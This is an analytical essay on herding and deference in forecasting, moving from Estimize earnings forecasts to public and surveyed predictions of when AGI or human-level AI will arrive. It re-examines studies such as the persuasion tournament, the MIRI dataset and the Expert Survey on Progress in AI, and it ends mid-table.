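Estimize is a website where professional analysts, students and other members of the public forecast companies' quarterly earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Da and Huang, combines records of what the site's users looked at with a randomised experiment.

The records cover 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015. For a typical announcement, users made about 36% of the forecasts after opening a page that showed the Estimize consensus and other people's forecasts. But people who know little may be more likely to look, so in 2015 Da and Huang had Estimize hide this information from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. They matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see everything. In the pilot round, they also compared blind users' forecasts before and after the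 page became visible.

| Comparison | Individual accuracy | Diversity | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who chose to look and users who did not, 2012–2015 | Those who looked had errors 0.7 cents smaller | Those who did not look were more diverse in 59% of cases | Those who did not look had the better average in 59% of cases |
| Randomly blinded users and matched users who could see the page, 2015 | Those who could see had errors 0.2 cents smaller | Those who could see had 11% less spread | Blind users had the better average in 62 of 103 cases |
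| The same users before and after the page became visible, pilot round | Revised forecasts were better for 10 of 13 companies | Blind forecasts were more diverse for 12 companies, with one tie | Blind average was better for 10 companies, revised average for 2, with one tie |

As in the Zurich experiment, seeing other forecasts helps individuals, reduces diversity and can harm the average. The random assignment also helps explain the 0.7 cents in the first row. When Da and Huang allowed for lasting differences between users, that figure fell to about 0.3 cents, close to the experimental result. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences between the people who looked at other forecasts and those who didn't.

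The evidence that the average became less accurate is weaker than the blind average's count of wins suggests. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for the 62 wins in 103 cases, but a plain sign test gives about 0.02. In the pilot, most of the blind average's ten wins were by less than half a cent, while one of its two losses, on the drug company Gilead, was by 2.9 cents. Across all 13 companies, the average error was almost identical before and after people saw the page.

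Blind users could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts, so the experiment did not test complete independence either. Da and Huang kept that consensus visible to give users with no information of their own a starting point. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of adding a second consensus. Hiding both might have had a larger effect or just produced more uninformed guesses.

Da and Huang call any positive weight on other people's forecasts herding. By the stricter definition used here, Estimize users exaggerated on average, because outcomes in the 2012–2015 data regularly fell closer to the consensus than the forecasts did. The implied stretch, b, was about 1.7 for people who had not looked at the page showing other people's forecasts and 1.2 for people who had. Looking at the page therefore brought individual forecasts closer to the best use of the available evidence. The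 average forecast can still become less accurate when people look, because it counts early forecasts more than once. The website's points system, which rewards bold forecasts that beat Wall Street, may have encouraged exaggeration.

In November 2015, Estimize stopped letting any user see other users' forecasts right away. Over the next year, its consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, compared with 57% before the change for the same companies and quarters of the year. The improvement was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts, and may have been due to chance. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better users or worse Wall Street forecasts, but the improvement is consistent with the experiment's result.

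### Superforecasters and experts argue about AI

Earnings forecasts resolve within months, while the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about AI decades into the future. Its 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks) made and discussed forecasts in four stages over four months. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked in teams, and each team summarised its members' main arguments.

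Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the AI forecasts as they stood when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022. One question asked when a single AI system would pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify it as an AI. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Another asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance of happening by 2050 and experts gave it 45.5%, though at most 15 experts answered. The two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, with the largest disagreements about AI.

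Convergence on AI was therefore incomplete, as Sarma and colleagues also noted. But we can't tell from the final gap of 14 years how much the groups converged. They could have moved a great deal closer, for example from 2036 and 2070, or started 14 years apart and not converged at all. Even with forecasts from every stage, we couldn't separate the effect of persuasion from that of four months of AI news, because the study had no control group.

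A survey after the tournament repeated a question about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, which some forecasters treat as a sign of transformative AI. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, while the experts' fell from 16.9% to 10%. The experts may have moved more, toward the superforecasters' view, but the drop could simply reflect who answered, since only 10 of the experts in this comparison had answered the question in the tournament and 58 answered it in the survey.

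The participants always had some exposure to outside opinion. One team's summary recommended deferring "somewhat" to the Metaculus forecast and to well-known individuals who had studied the question. Even participants who never discussed AI with each other could therefore have moved towards the same published date.

### What Metaculus hides, and for how long

Metaculus hides its community forecast when a question opens and reveals it later. Otherwise the first few answers, which might be poor, could influence everyone after them. Early forecasters have to form their own view of the question, although they can still look up the community's forecasts on similar ones.

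This protection fades over time because the community forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight than the early, independent ones. On a question about AGI that stays open for years, most people will make their first forecast after the community forecast has become visible.

A Metaculus user who informally checked the platform's data found little evidence of herding, and no sign that any herding grew as more people forecast a question. Forecasters strongly preferred multiples of five. They also tended to choose the exact median, even when it wasn't a multiple of five.

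The preference for the median could come from copying or from a lack of private information. Rounding can also hide copying. If the community forecast is 42% and someone whose own estimate is 31% moves most of the way towards it, she may write 40%, which looks like a preference for round numbers. And if people herd just as strongly with 20 forecasters as with 200, a test for whether herding grows with the number of forecasters won't detect it. The analysis makes it less likely that copying becomes extreme on popular questions, but it can't rule out moderate, steady copying of the community forecast.

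### Asking the same AI systems

Hiding the community forecast does not stop forecasters from privately asking the same AI system. Any errors they took from it would be shared, and their forecasts would agree more than they should. Suppose a hundred people each have a typical error of 10 years. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 1 year. If half the variance of each person's error comes from a system they all consulted, it is 7.1 years, and adding more people barely reduces it.

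In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) argues that AI systems have already created the conditions for this. He asked three older language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula for averaging correlated errors, three such models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

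That correlation is less striking than it looks, because the error on a yes-or-no question is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters each say 40% or 60% at random, and half of the events happen. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts are uncorrelated. Spiro compares 0.77 with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those come from a different study. A fairer test would measure the correlation between individual people's errors on the same 568 questions.

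The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The models answered in 2025, and the training data for some of them may have included the outcomes, but Spiro found a similar correlation after removing the questions where this seemed most likely.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Community forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. After he allowed for the outcomes, the remaining shift towards the models was about 0.2 percentage points for every 10-point gap between the community and the models, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a shift of that size.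 It also used answers from models that did not exist when the community forecasts moved, so it could have missed the influence of the models people were using in early 2023.

Spiro found similar errors across three models but has not detected any effect on human forecasts, so his warning that people will increasingly make the same mistakes because they consult the same systems is still a prediction. It is more plausible for casual forecasters than for the Metaculus community, whose forecasts were much more accurate than the models'.

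### Whether newcomers moved more

None of these studies tests whether experience changes how strongly people respond to other forecasts. Lorenz and colleagues recruited students to answer general-knowledge questions, as did Gürçay and colleagues. The superforecasters and experts in the tournament had different kinds of experience, but neither group consisted of newcomers, and the tournament did not randomise what they saw. The Metaculus analysis and Spiro's study group people with long and short records together.

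The Estimize study comes closest to testing whether newcomers herd more than veterans. Da and Huang knew how many forecasts each user had made, and used this to check that blind users resembled the users they were matched with. They also used it as one measure of influence, and found that people gave the consensus more weight when many prolific users had already contributed to it. This is evidence about whose forecasts people follow, not about whether newcomers follow others more than veterans do. Influential users did not have better accuracy records, so deferring to the most active forecasters did not reliably mean deferring to the best ones.

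People differ in how easily others sway them, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using those differences to get better group estimates. Experience could matter by changing how confident people are. Gürçay and colleagues model a person's second answer as a mixture of her first answer and the group's median, where the weight on her first answer is the share of the group she thinks she will outperform.

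Suppose a newcomer and a veteran in a group of ten both have evidence that an AI milestone is 8 years away, while the group's median forecast is 20 years. If the newcomer expects to beat two people, she will move two-tenths of the way from the median toward her evidence and say 17.6 years. If the veteran expects to beat eight, she will move eight-tenths of the way and say 10.4. If each one's evidence is as precise as the median, both should say 14, so the newcomer is herding and the veteran is exaggerating. Gürçay and colleagues cite research that finds only a weak link between confidence and accuracy, so the veteran's confidence would be a poor guide to how much she knows.

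## Public AI predictions and deference among forecasters

People who publish predictions about AI decide for themselves whether to publish, which date to give and whose work to consult, so agreement among them could come from copying, shared evidence or similarities among those who choose to publish. This section uses predicted dates that people have volunteered since the 1950s and two surveys of people who follow the risks of AI closely.

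### Ninety-five dates in a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed predicted dates for AI with roughly human ability. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI, of which only 95 gave such a date.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if the entry summarised several opinions. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He also had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" described a range or a deadline. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, people who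 expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but taking midpoints could put their predictions 50 years apart.

Predictions often differed by fifty years, yet 34 of the 95 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala mention the popular explanation that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during her current career. If so, forecasters could settle on similar dates for career reasons, without copying one another. Some may also have chosen twenty years because it is a round number.

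If forecasters had all copied one date, such as 2000, the time they predicted until AI would have shrunk as that date approached. AI Impacts found that people predicting before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, and that the year of a prediction had a correlation of only 0.13 with the predicted number of years until AI. So forecasters don't seem to have settled on a fixed date. They may have copied "about twenty years" from each other, or each may have independently thought that AI was a couple of decades away. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so comparing periods is a weak test.

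### Experts, non-experts and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala originally concluded that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts. In their data, 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This seemed to suggest that AI researchers had little private information about timelines, or didn't use it.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced that conclusion to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", which apparently meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. An AI researcher who explained her forecast with a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.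 The error doesn't affect the overall count of 34 in 95, because that count doesn't depend on who was an expert.

AI Impacts had already sorted the forecasters by field. Armstrong calculated new shares for those groups, and Grace published them with the correction. The table's last column gives AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
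|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now look quite different, but they are very small. The data contain only 13 predictions by AGI researchers, so each one changes that group's share by about 8 percentage points. Technical knowledge also does not explain the whole pattern, since futurists gave dates close to those of AGI researchers, while other AI researchers gave much later ones.

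AI Impacts also cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, and repeat predictions that the same person made within ten years, and it added a few that were missing. Removing repeats matters for judging how widely people agree, because someone who gives the same date in four interviews has supplied only one opinion. The median of Armstrong's single-year estimates stayed at 2030, while the mean rose from 2040 to 2046 because a few extreme dates affect it strongly.

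### Do people predict AI within their own lifetime?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who expected to upload their minds to computers. She had compared their predicted dates with the years in which they would turn seventy, and according to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. Maes did not keep the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) drew on her observation and a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau to propose the "Maes-Garreau law" that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime.

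People often understand the law in a stronger form, in which forecasters place the technology just before their own death. If everyone expects to live to 80, a forecaster of 30 should then say 50 years and a forecaster of 60 should say 20, so each extra year of age should shorten the forecast by a year. Kelly's version only sets an upper limit on the forecast, which is lower for older people.

The data on human-level AI count heavily against the strong form. AI Impacts found practically no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about nine would fall in that range.

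Kelly made his own count of predictions of the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI would transform the world beyond what people can now imagine. Half of the forecasters expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100. This is weak evidence of wishful thinking, because a 40-year-old who says "twenty years" will fit the Maes-Garreau law whatever her motive. Kelly also suggests a more innocent explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that a wish to escape death should affect predictions of mind uploading more than predictions of human-level AI, which would not directly save anyone. Maes might therefore have been right about the people she studied.

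The near-zero correlation also suggests that older people who made public predictions did not lean towards earlier or later dates than younger ones. We can't infer from it whether they herded less, because the correlation could be zero even if older forecasters gave more extreme dates in both directions.

### Early dates are more likely to reach the public

People are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it, and somebody who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than somebody who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes these and other reasons why early dates are overrepresented in public. In one of its examples, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect AI before 2050 will mention it. Someone collecting predictions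 from the books would find five, with a median in the mid-2020s, although the median for all ten writers was about 2050.

How people record predictions can add to the problem. An earlier version of the MIRI collection included Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to identify the machine) by 2029, but left out Mitch Kapor, who bet against him.

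Surveys should be less prone to this bias because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions and normally answer anonymously. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. Three surveys gave dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date two years earlier, and three gave dates within the statements' range. From this, AI Impacts estimates that public statements are biased by up to about a decade.

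The same difference may go back to the early years of the field. All six public predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that 63 researchers surveyed by the AI pioneer Donald Michie were apparently more pessimistic, but the survey offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so it can't give a precise median.

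Public statements could predict earlier dates because people who expect early dates speak up more often, or because speakers exaggerate to get attention, as in the publicity model of Laster and colleagues. A researcher could test this by asking people who have published dates to also forecast anonymously. If their anonymous dates were later, they probably exaggerated in public. If the dates matched, the better explanation would be who chooses to speak.

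People also select themselves into the field, since someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of roughly two decades between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers as about the largest effect this selection could have. Part of the gap may exist because AGI researchers have seen evidence that others missed.

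Selection can bias a group even if none of its members are biased. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, describes hypothetical experts who are perfectly rational and start with the same beliefs and values, but happen to come across different evidence. Those whose early evidence favours a field's central claim are more likely to join the field. Specialist meetings add another round of selection. A reader commenting on *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gave this as a reason for leaving out surveys from AGI conferences, whose participants were "extremely self-selected".

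### AI safety leaders in February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before that year's summit, its organisers surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted it.

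The median respondent gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the question had covered only computer work, because robotics might delay the automation of physical jobs.

Readers of the results objected to the sample, which may make the close agreement among these 59 people weaker evidence. One pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders. People who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would probably not attend such a summit. The survey weakly supports this objection, because respondents with earlier AGI dates tended to see a greater risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment (correlation −0.25).

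Another critic said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent believers in those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention, and that many attendees had probably completed the survey before engaging with the memos. This exchange was about how to divide resources between risks, but shared reading could also narrow the range of predicted AI timelines.

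If the organisers know when each person answered, they could check whether people who had read the memos gave more similar answers than people who had not. If so, that would suggest the memos influenced them, although people who answer late may differ in other ways. If the early answers were just as similar, selection or earlier shared influences would explain the similarity better than the memos would.

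### Whom people defer to

A forecaster defers to someone on AI timelines when she adopts that person's forecast, or moves towards it, because she trusts their judgement. She is herding only if she gives that forecast more weight than it deserves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who quote a timeline have worked one out themselves. He worried that they treat each other's dates as independent evidence when all of the dates might come from the same ten or so people.

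Clarke then helped run a survey called "Deference on AI timelines". In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where AI risk is often discussed, ranked the three people they deferred to most. They could also name themselves, which amounted to claiming an independent view.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built a forecasting model based on comparisons with biology. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. The next most common answers were the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Weighting first choices more heavily than second and third choices made little difference to the overall results.

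There are fewer separate sources than names. Clarke and his co-author put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in a single cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Some of the less popular people named may also have deferred to the popular ones.

The number of independent views may be overstated too. Respondents could name themselves and still defer to two others, and the survey did not ask how much weight they gave each person. It also didn't define how much thought makes a view independent. One respondent later admitted that they had probably claimed an independent view when they had only confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions absorbed from the people around them. Another commenter suggested that people like to say they have their own view, even in an anonymous survey, because it seems impressive.

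Anyone could take part in the survey, and people with their own views may have been more eager to do so. We therefore can't infer from the 91 respondents how common deference is among users of the two websites, let alone among AI researchers. The survey also collected only names, so it can't show whether newcomers defer more than veterans.

### Five forecasts from one source

Suppose a reader knows that the consensus forecast puts some milestone 20 years away, with a typical error of 10 years. She then hears five people say that the evidence points to 8 years.

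| Person | What she says | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 years | A model she built, with a typical error of 10 years |
| B | 8 years | A's report |
| C | 8 years | A conversation with B, whose arguments seemed convincing |
| D | 8 years | Trust in A and C |
| E | 8 years | The average of what B, C and D told her |

Only A has produced any evidence, so the best forecast is still 14 years, as in the first worked example, with a typical error of about 7 years. If the reader counts five independent pieces of evidence, each as precise as the consensus, she will forecast (20 + 5 × 8) / 6, or 10 years, and expect a typical error of about 4 years. Her forecast will be four years too early given the evidence, and she will be much too confident in it.

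None of the five has lied, and C may sincerely believe that her view is her own. In a comment on Clarke's article, a user called Emrik argues that people often defer without noticing, because they accept technical reasons mainly out of trust in the person giving them. That person may also have left out the counterarguments.

Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, described what seems to be a real case. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain level of capability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. He spoke to a couple of these trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning. AI reached that level about a year later, as Hassabis had predicted, but the people who repeated his prediction had added little or no evidence for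 it.

### When deferring makes sense

Gaensbauer's acquaintances reached a correct forecast with almost no effort. Most people don't have time to study AI timelines in depth, and a newcomer whose own evidence is poor should give it little weight. In the experiments in Zurich and on Estimize, individuals also became more accurate when they saw other people's answers.

But someone who adopts another person's date without understanding the reasons won't know how to revise it when something changes. If A's model assumes that computing power will keep getting cheaper and it doesn't, A can work out a new date, while D has to wait for A to publish one. Deferring also deprives the group of information. If D had spent a week on her own rough estimate, it might have been worse than A's, but a reader could have learned something from it.

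Clarke asks people to report whom they defer to and how, not to stop deferring altogether. For example, someone might say that they thought for half an hour, put their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030. Forecasters can also keep two dates, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. Emrik warns that the two tend to blend over time. Still, if forecasters publish both, readers can average the independent views without counting one person's model several times.

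People often describe their deference only loosely. In an online discussion of *broad timelines*, one participant gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development in under two and a half years, and a 50% chance in under five. The participant added that deferring to other experts would not move these dates much later. This could mean that the participant trusted experts with similar views, or gave other views little weight. The difference matters because in the first case the participant's forecast may overlap with forecasts the reader has already counted.

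People can also react against those they distrust. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's article, called this "anti-deference". He imagined AI safety researchers expecting AGI even sooner because the sceptic Gary Marcus had said that current methods can't lead to it. Unless their own evidence justified the change, they would be exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive, even if they all agreed.

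### When timelines move together

Forecasters who change their dates in the same month may have copied somebody or reacted to the same news. Their starting points can help to tell these apart. Suppose three forecasters expect a milestone in 5, 10 and 30 years. Good news about AI progress might lead each to cut the remaining time by a fifth, whereas if a famous forecaster published a date 8 years away, each might move halfway towards it.

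| Forecaster | Before | After the news | After the famous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 years | 4 | 6.5 |
| G | 10 years | 8 | 9 |
| H | 30 years | 24 | 19 |

G's revisions are similar in both cases, so they reveal little. F's are more informative because she moves to an earlier date after the news but to a later one after the famous forecast. Researchers should therefore look closely at people who already expected the milestone sooner than the famous forecaster did. If F moved towards the famous forecaster's date, that would show influence, though not necessarily herding.

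The reasons forecasters give for their revisions can also help. *clarifying how our ai timelines forecasts have changed since* includes a dated record of median AGI forecasts from one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

| Date of forecast | Median | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's own model gave shorter timelines than expected, and AI systems did better than expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering |
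| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model predicted superhuman programming ability by 2027 and 2028 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift", meaning that AI tools can slow down the people who use them |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from a newer model |

In April 2025 the forecaster expected superhuman programming in 2030, two or three years later than the model's forecast, because the model might be wrong and other approaches seemed to point to longer timelines. They then added a year to get a date for AGI.

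The July revision had two kinds of reasons behind it, and they should affect different forecasters. Anyone could react to public evidence that AI tools slow people down, including forecasters who had never used the model. But the corrections to the model should have affected only people who relied on it, directly or through someone else. If a group of forecasters had all pushed their dates two years later that summer, a researcher could have checked whether those with no connection to the model did so too. Without that comparison, the researcher might conclude that five people who had taken their dates from the model had each reacted independently to the same news.

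Matching dates are even harder to interpret than matching revisions. In early 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI and the median of the 59 safety leaders were both about 2033. The two groups may read many of the same forecasts, but Metaculus's bar for AGI is fairly low, so they may not have been predicting the same thing. Individual forecasters were also far less certain than a single year suggests. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

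## What surveys of AI researchers show about experience

Unlike collections of public predictions, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI includes researchers who would never announce a timeline. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a statistically significant effect on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence. Surveys of similar researchers in 2016 and 2019 found no significant effect either.

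The comparisons of newcomers and veterans are weak evidence that the two groups think alike. They involved few people and used average forecasts, which show little about who copies whom.

### How large a difference the surveys could miss

In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). To look for an effect of experience, Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by time in the field, with 65, 36, 48 and 59 members (208 in total). The four groups based on citations had 53, 56, 63 and 57 members (229 in total).

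The groups are most likely so small because Grace and colleagues looked up citations and PhD start years for a random sample of only 369 respondents. About 62% of all respondents gave an HLMI forecast, and 62% of 369 is about 228, almost exactly the number in the citation groups. "Time in the field" probably means years since starting a PhD, as it did in the 2016 survey. If so, people who moved into AI late in their careers would count as veterans.

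Small groups are a problem because individual forecasts vary so much. The standard errors published for the 2016 survey imply that about two thirds of respondents gave a number of years between 0.3 and 3.3 times the typical answer. If the typical answer is 24 years, as in 2023, that range is about 7 to 80 years.

If forecasts varied as much in 2023, a comparison of the newest and longest-serving groups could have missed a gap of ten years. If newcomers typically expected HLMI in 19 years and veterans in 30, the comparison would have had little better than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For a four-in-five chance, the true figures would have to be about 18 and 33 years.

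*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) used the 2016 survey to estimate how respondents' predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) varied with seniority, citations, gender, region and question format. People one standard deviation more senior than average put HLMI about 10% further away, but the data were compatible with anything from 15% nearer to 42% further away. People with more citations put it slightly nearer.

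Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a similar analysis on 289 researchers surveyed in 2019 and early 2020, measuring experience as years since a first degree. Researchers with longer careers gave slightly earlier dates, and those with more citations gave slightly later ones, the reverse of the 2016 results. None of the four estimates from the two analyses was statistically significant, and we would expect such changes of direction by chance. The size of Zhang and colleagues' standard error suggests that they used the same scale as the 2016 analysis. If they did, their estimate for experience is the more precise one, and it is compatible with dates between 21% nearer and 6% further away for each standard deviation of experience.

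These results are weak evidence against a large effect of lived experience. If people simply extrapolate from the years they have seen, newcomers in 2023 should have expected HLMI much sooner than veterans. Respondents did think progress had sped up. When Grace and colleagues asked in which half of their time in their area progress had been faster, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years.

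Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it, and projected that pace forwards. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly. People may base their HLMI dates partly on progress in their own area, or the match may be a coincidence, since many areas could reach human level before machines can do every task. A better test would be whether people who had seen faster progress in their own area also gave earlier HLMI dates.

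### Equal averages, unequal spread

Even a precise comparison of averages would not show whether newcomers herd more. Herding pulls forecasts toward the consensus from both sides, so it can leave the average unchanged. Five newcomers might forecast 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 years, while five veterans forecast 4, 14, 24, 34 and 44. Both groups average 24 years, but the veterans' forecasts are spread two and a half times as widely.

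Grace and colleagues published an average probability curve for each experience group, and we can't tell from these curves how much the forecasts within a group differed. If a group's curve shows a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, every member may have said 50%, or half may have said 0% and the other half 100%.

Zhang and colleagues compared how widely forecasts of narrower milestones varied between the 2016 and 2019 samples, but not between newcomers and veterans. To compare the spread by experience, a researcher could start from the anonymised responses that AI Impacts has made public, as described in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but would need each respondent's time in the field as well as their HLMI forecast. Exact PhD years and citation counts could identify individuals, so an anonymised file might give these only in broad bands.

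A comparison of groups of about 60 people each would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a big difference, such as veterans' forecasts varying about 40% more than newcomers'. The researcher would first have to adjust for question format, which strongly affects people's answers. A wider spread among veterans could mean either less herding or better private information, as with any measure of distance from the consensus.

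### Region and question format

Two other factors had much clearer effects than experience. The table compares them across the three surveys.

| Factor | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since PhD or first degree | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Citations | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Region of first degree | Asia 30 years, North America 74 | Asia about 38% sooner than North America | Asia 11 years sooner than all other regions combined |
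| Naming years instead of probabilities | About 29% sooner | About 43% sooner | 17 years instead of 34 |

The percentages for 2019 differ from the 49% and 57% in the text by Zhang and colleagues, apparently because they read logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages. They also warn that none of their results would remain significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. But the same two effects appear in the 2016 and 2023 surveys, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

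Sample size explains part of the contrast between region and experience. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had regional data for 1,609 people who forecast HLMI, nearly eight times as many as in the time-in-field groups. The regional comparison could reliably detect a gap as small as the one between 22 and 26 years. The experience comparison could have missed an effect as large as the regional one.

The regional gap might be a sign of local herding. Researchers who trained in China and those who trained in the United States may hear different views from their teachers and colleagues, and each group may move towards the views it hears. The two groups may also have different evidence or understand the question differently.

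Studying researchers who move abroad could help distinguish these explanations. Grace and colleagues note that many of the Asian respondents in 2016 were studying or working outside Asia. If people copy those around them, a researcher who took her first degree in Beijing and has worked in Boston for ten years should give dates closer to those of her American colleagues than someone who has just arrived does. If the gap comes from early training or from how people interpret the question, the years in Boston should matter less. This comparison would also reveal more about experience than comparing all newcomers with all veterans, because it would take into account whom researchers had worked with.

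Question format affects the answers of respondents of every background. Someone with a settled view should give matching dates whether asked for years or probabilities. But in 2023, the typical 50% date was 2040 among respondents asked for years and 2057 among those asked for probabilities. The headline figure of 2047 therefore depends on the decision to combine the two groups.

Grace and colleagues treat this as a serious criticism of their own survey. They argue that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording lead to large changes in answers, even the pooled answer to a question may not be an accurate guide. They cite an extreme case from outside the field, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events. They think AI researchers may be less easily swayed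 because they know the subject and have quantitative training.

The gap of about 70 years between HLMI and the full automation of every occupation raises the same concern. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. In the newest round, the gap was still 56 years, with full automation expected by 2098, according to Portfolio.

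These effects suggest that many respondents have little private information about HLMI. In 2016, a third of those asked said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when it would arrive. People without a settled view have to come up with an answer on the spot, and the years or probabilities in the question are easy starting points.

If veterans have firmer views than newcomers, their forecasts should differ less between the two formats. Because the survey assigns formats at random, a researcher could test this without waiting for HLMI, but would need far more people than the published experience groups contain. Even if the format had no effect on veterans and halved newcomers' predicted time to HLMI, a test with groups of about 60 would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

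### Veterans and the risk of extremely bad outcomes

Experience is more visibly associated with opinions about risk. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among all respondents, 57.8% gave this at least a 5% chance. The table shows the same share for respondents above various levels of seniority.

| Measure of seniority | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
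|---|---|---|---|
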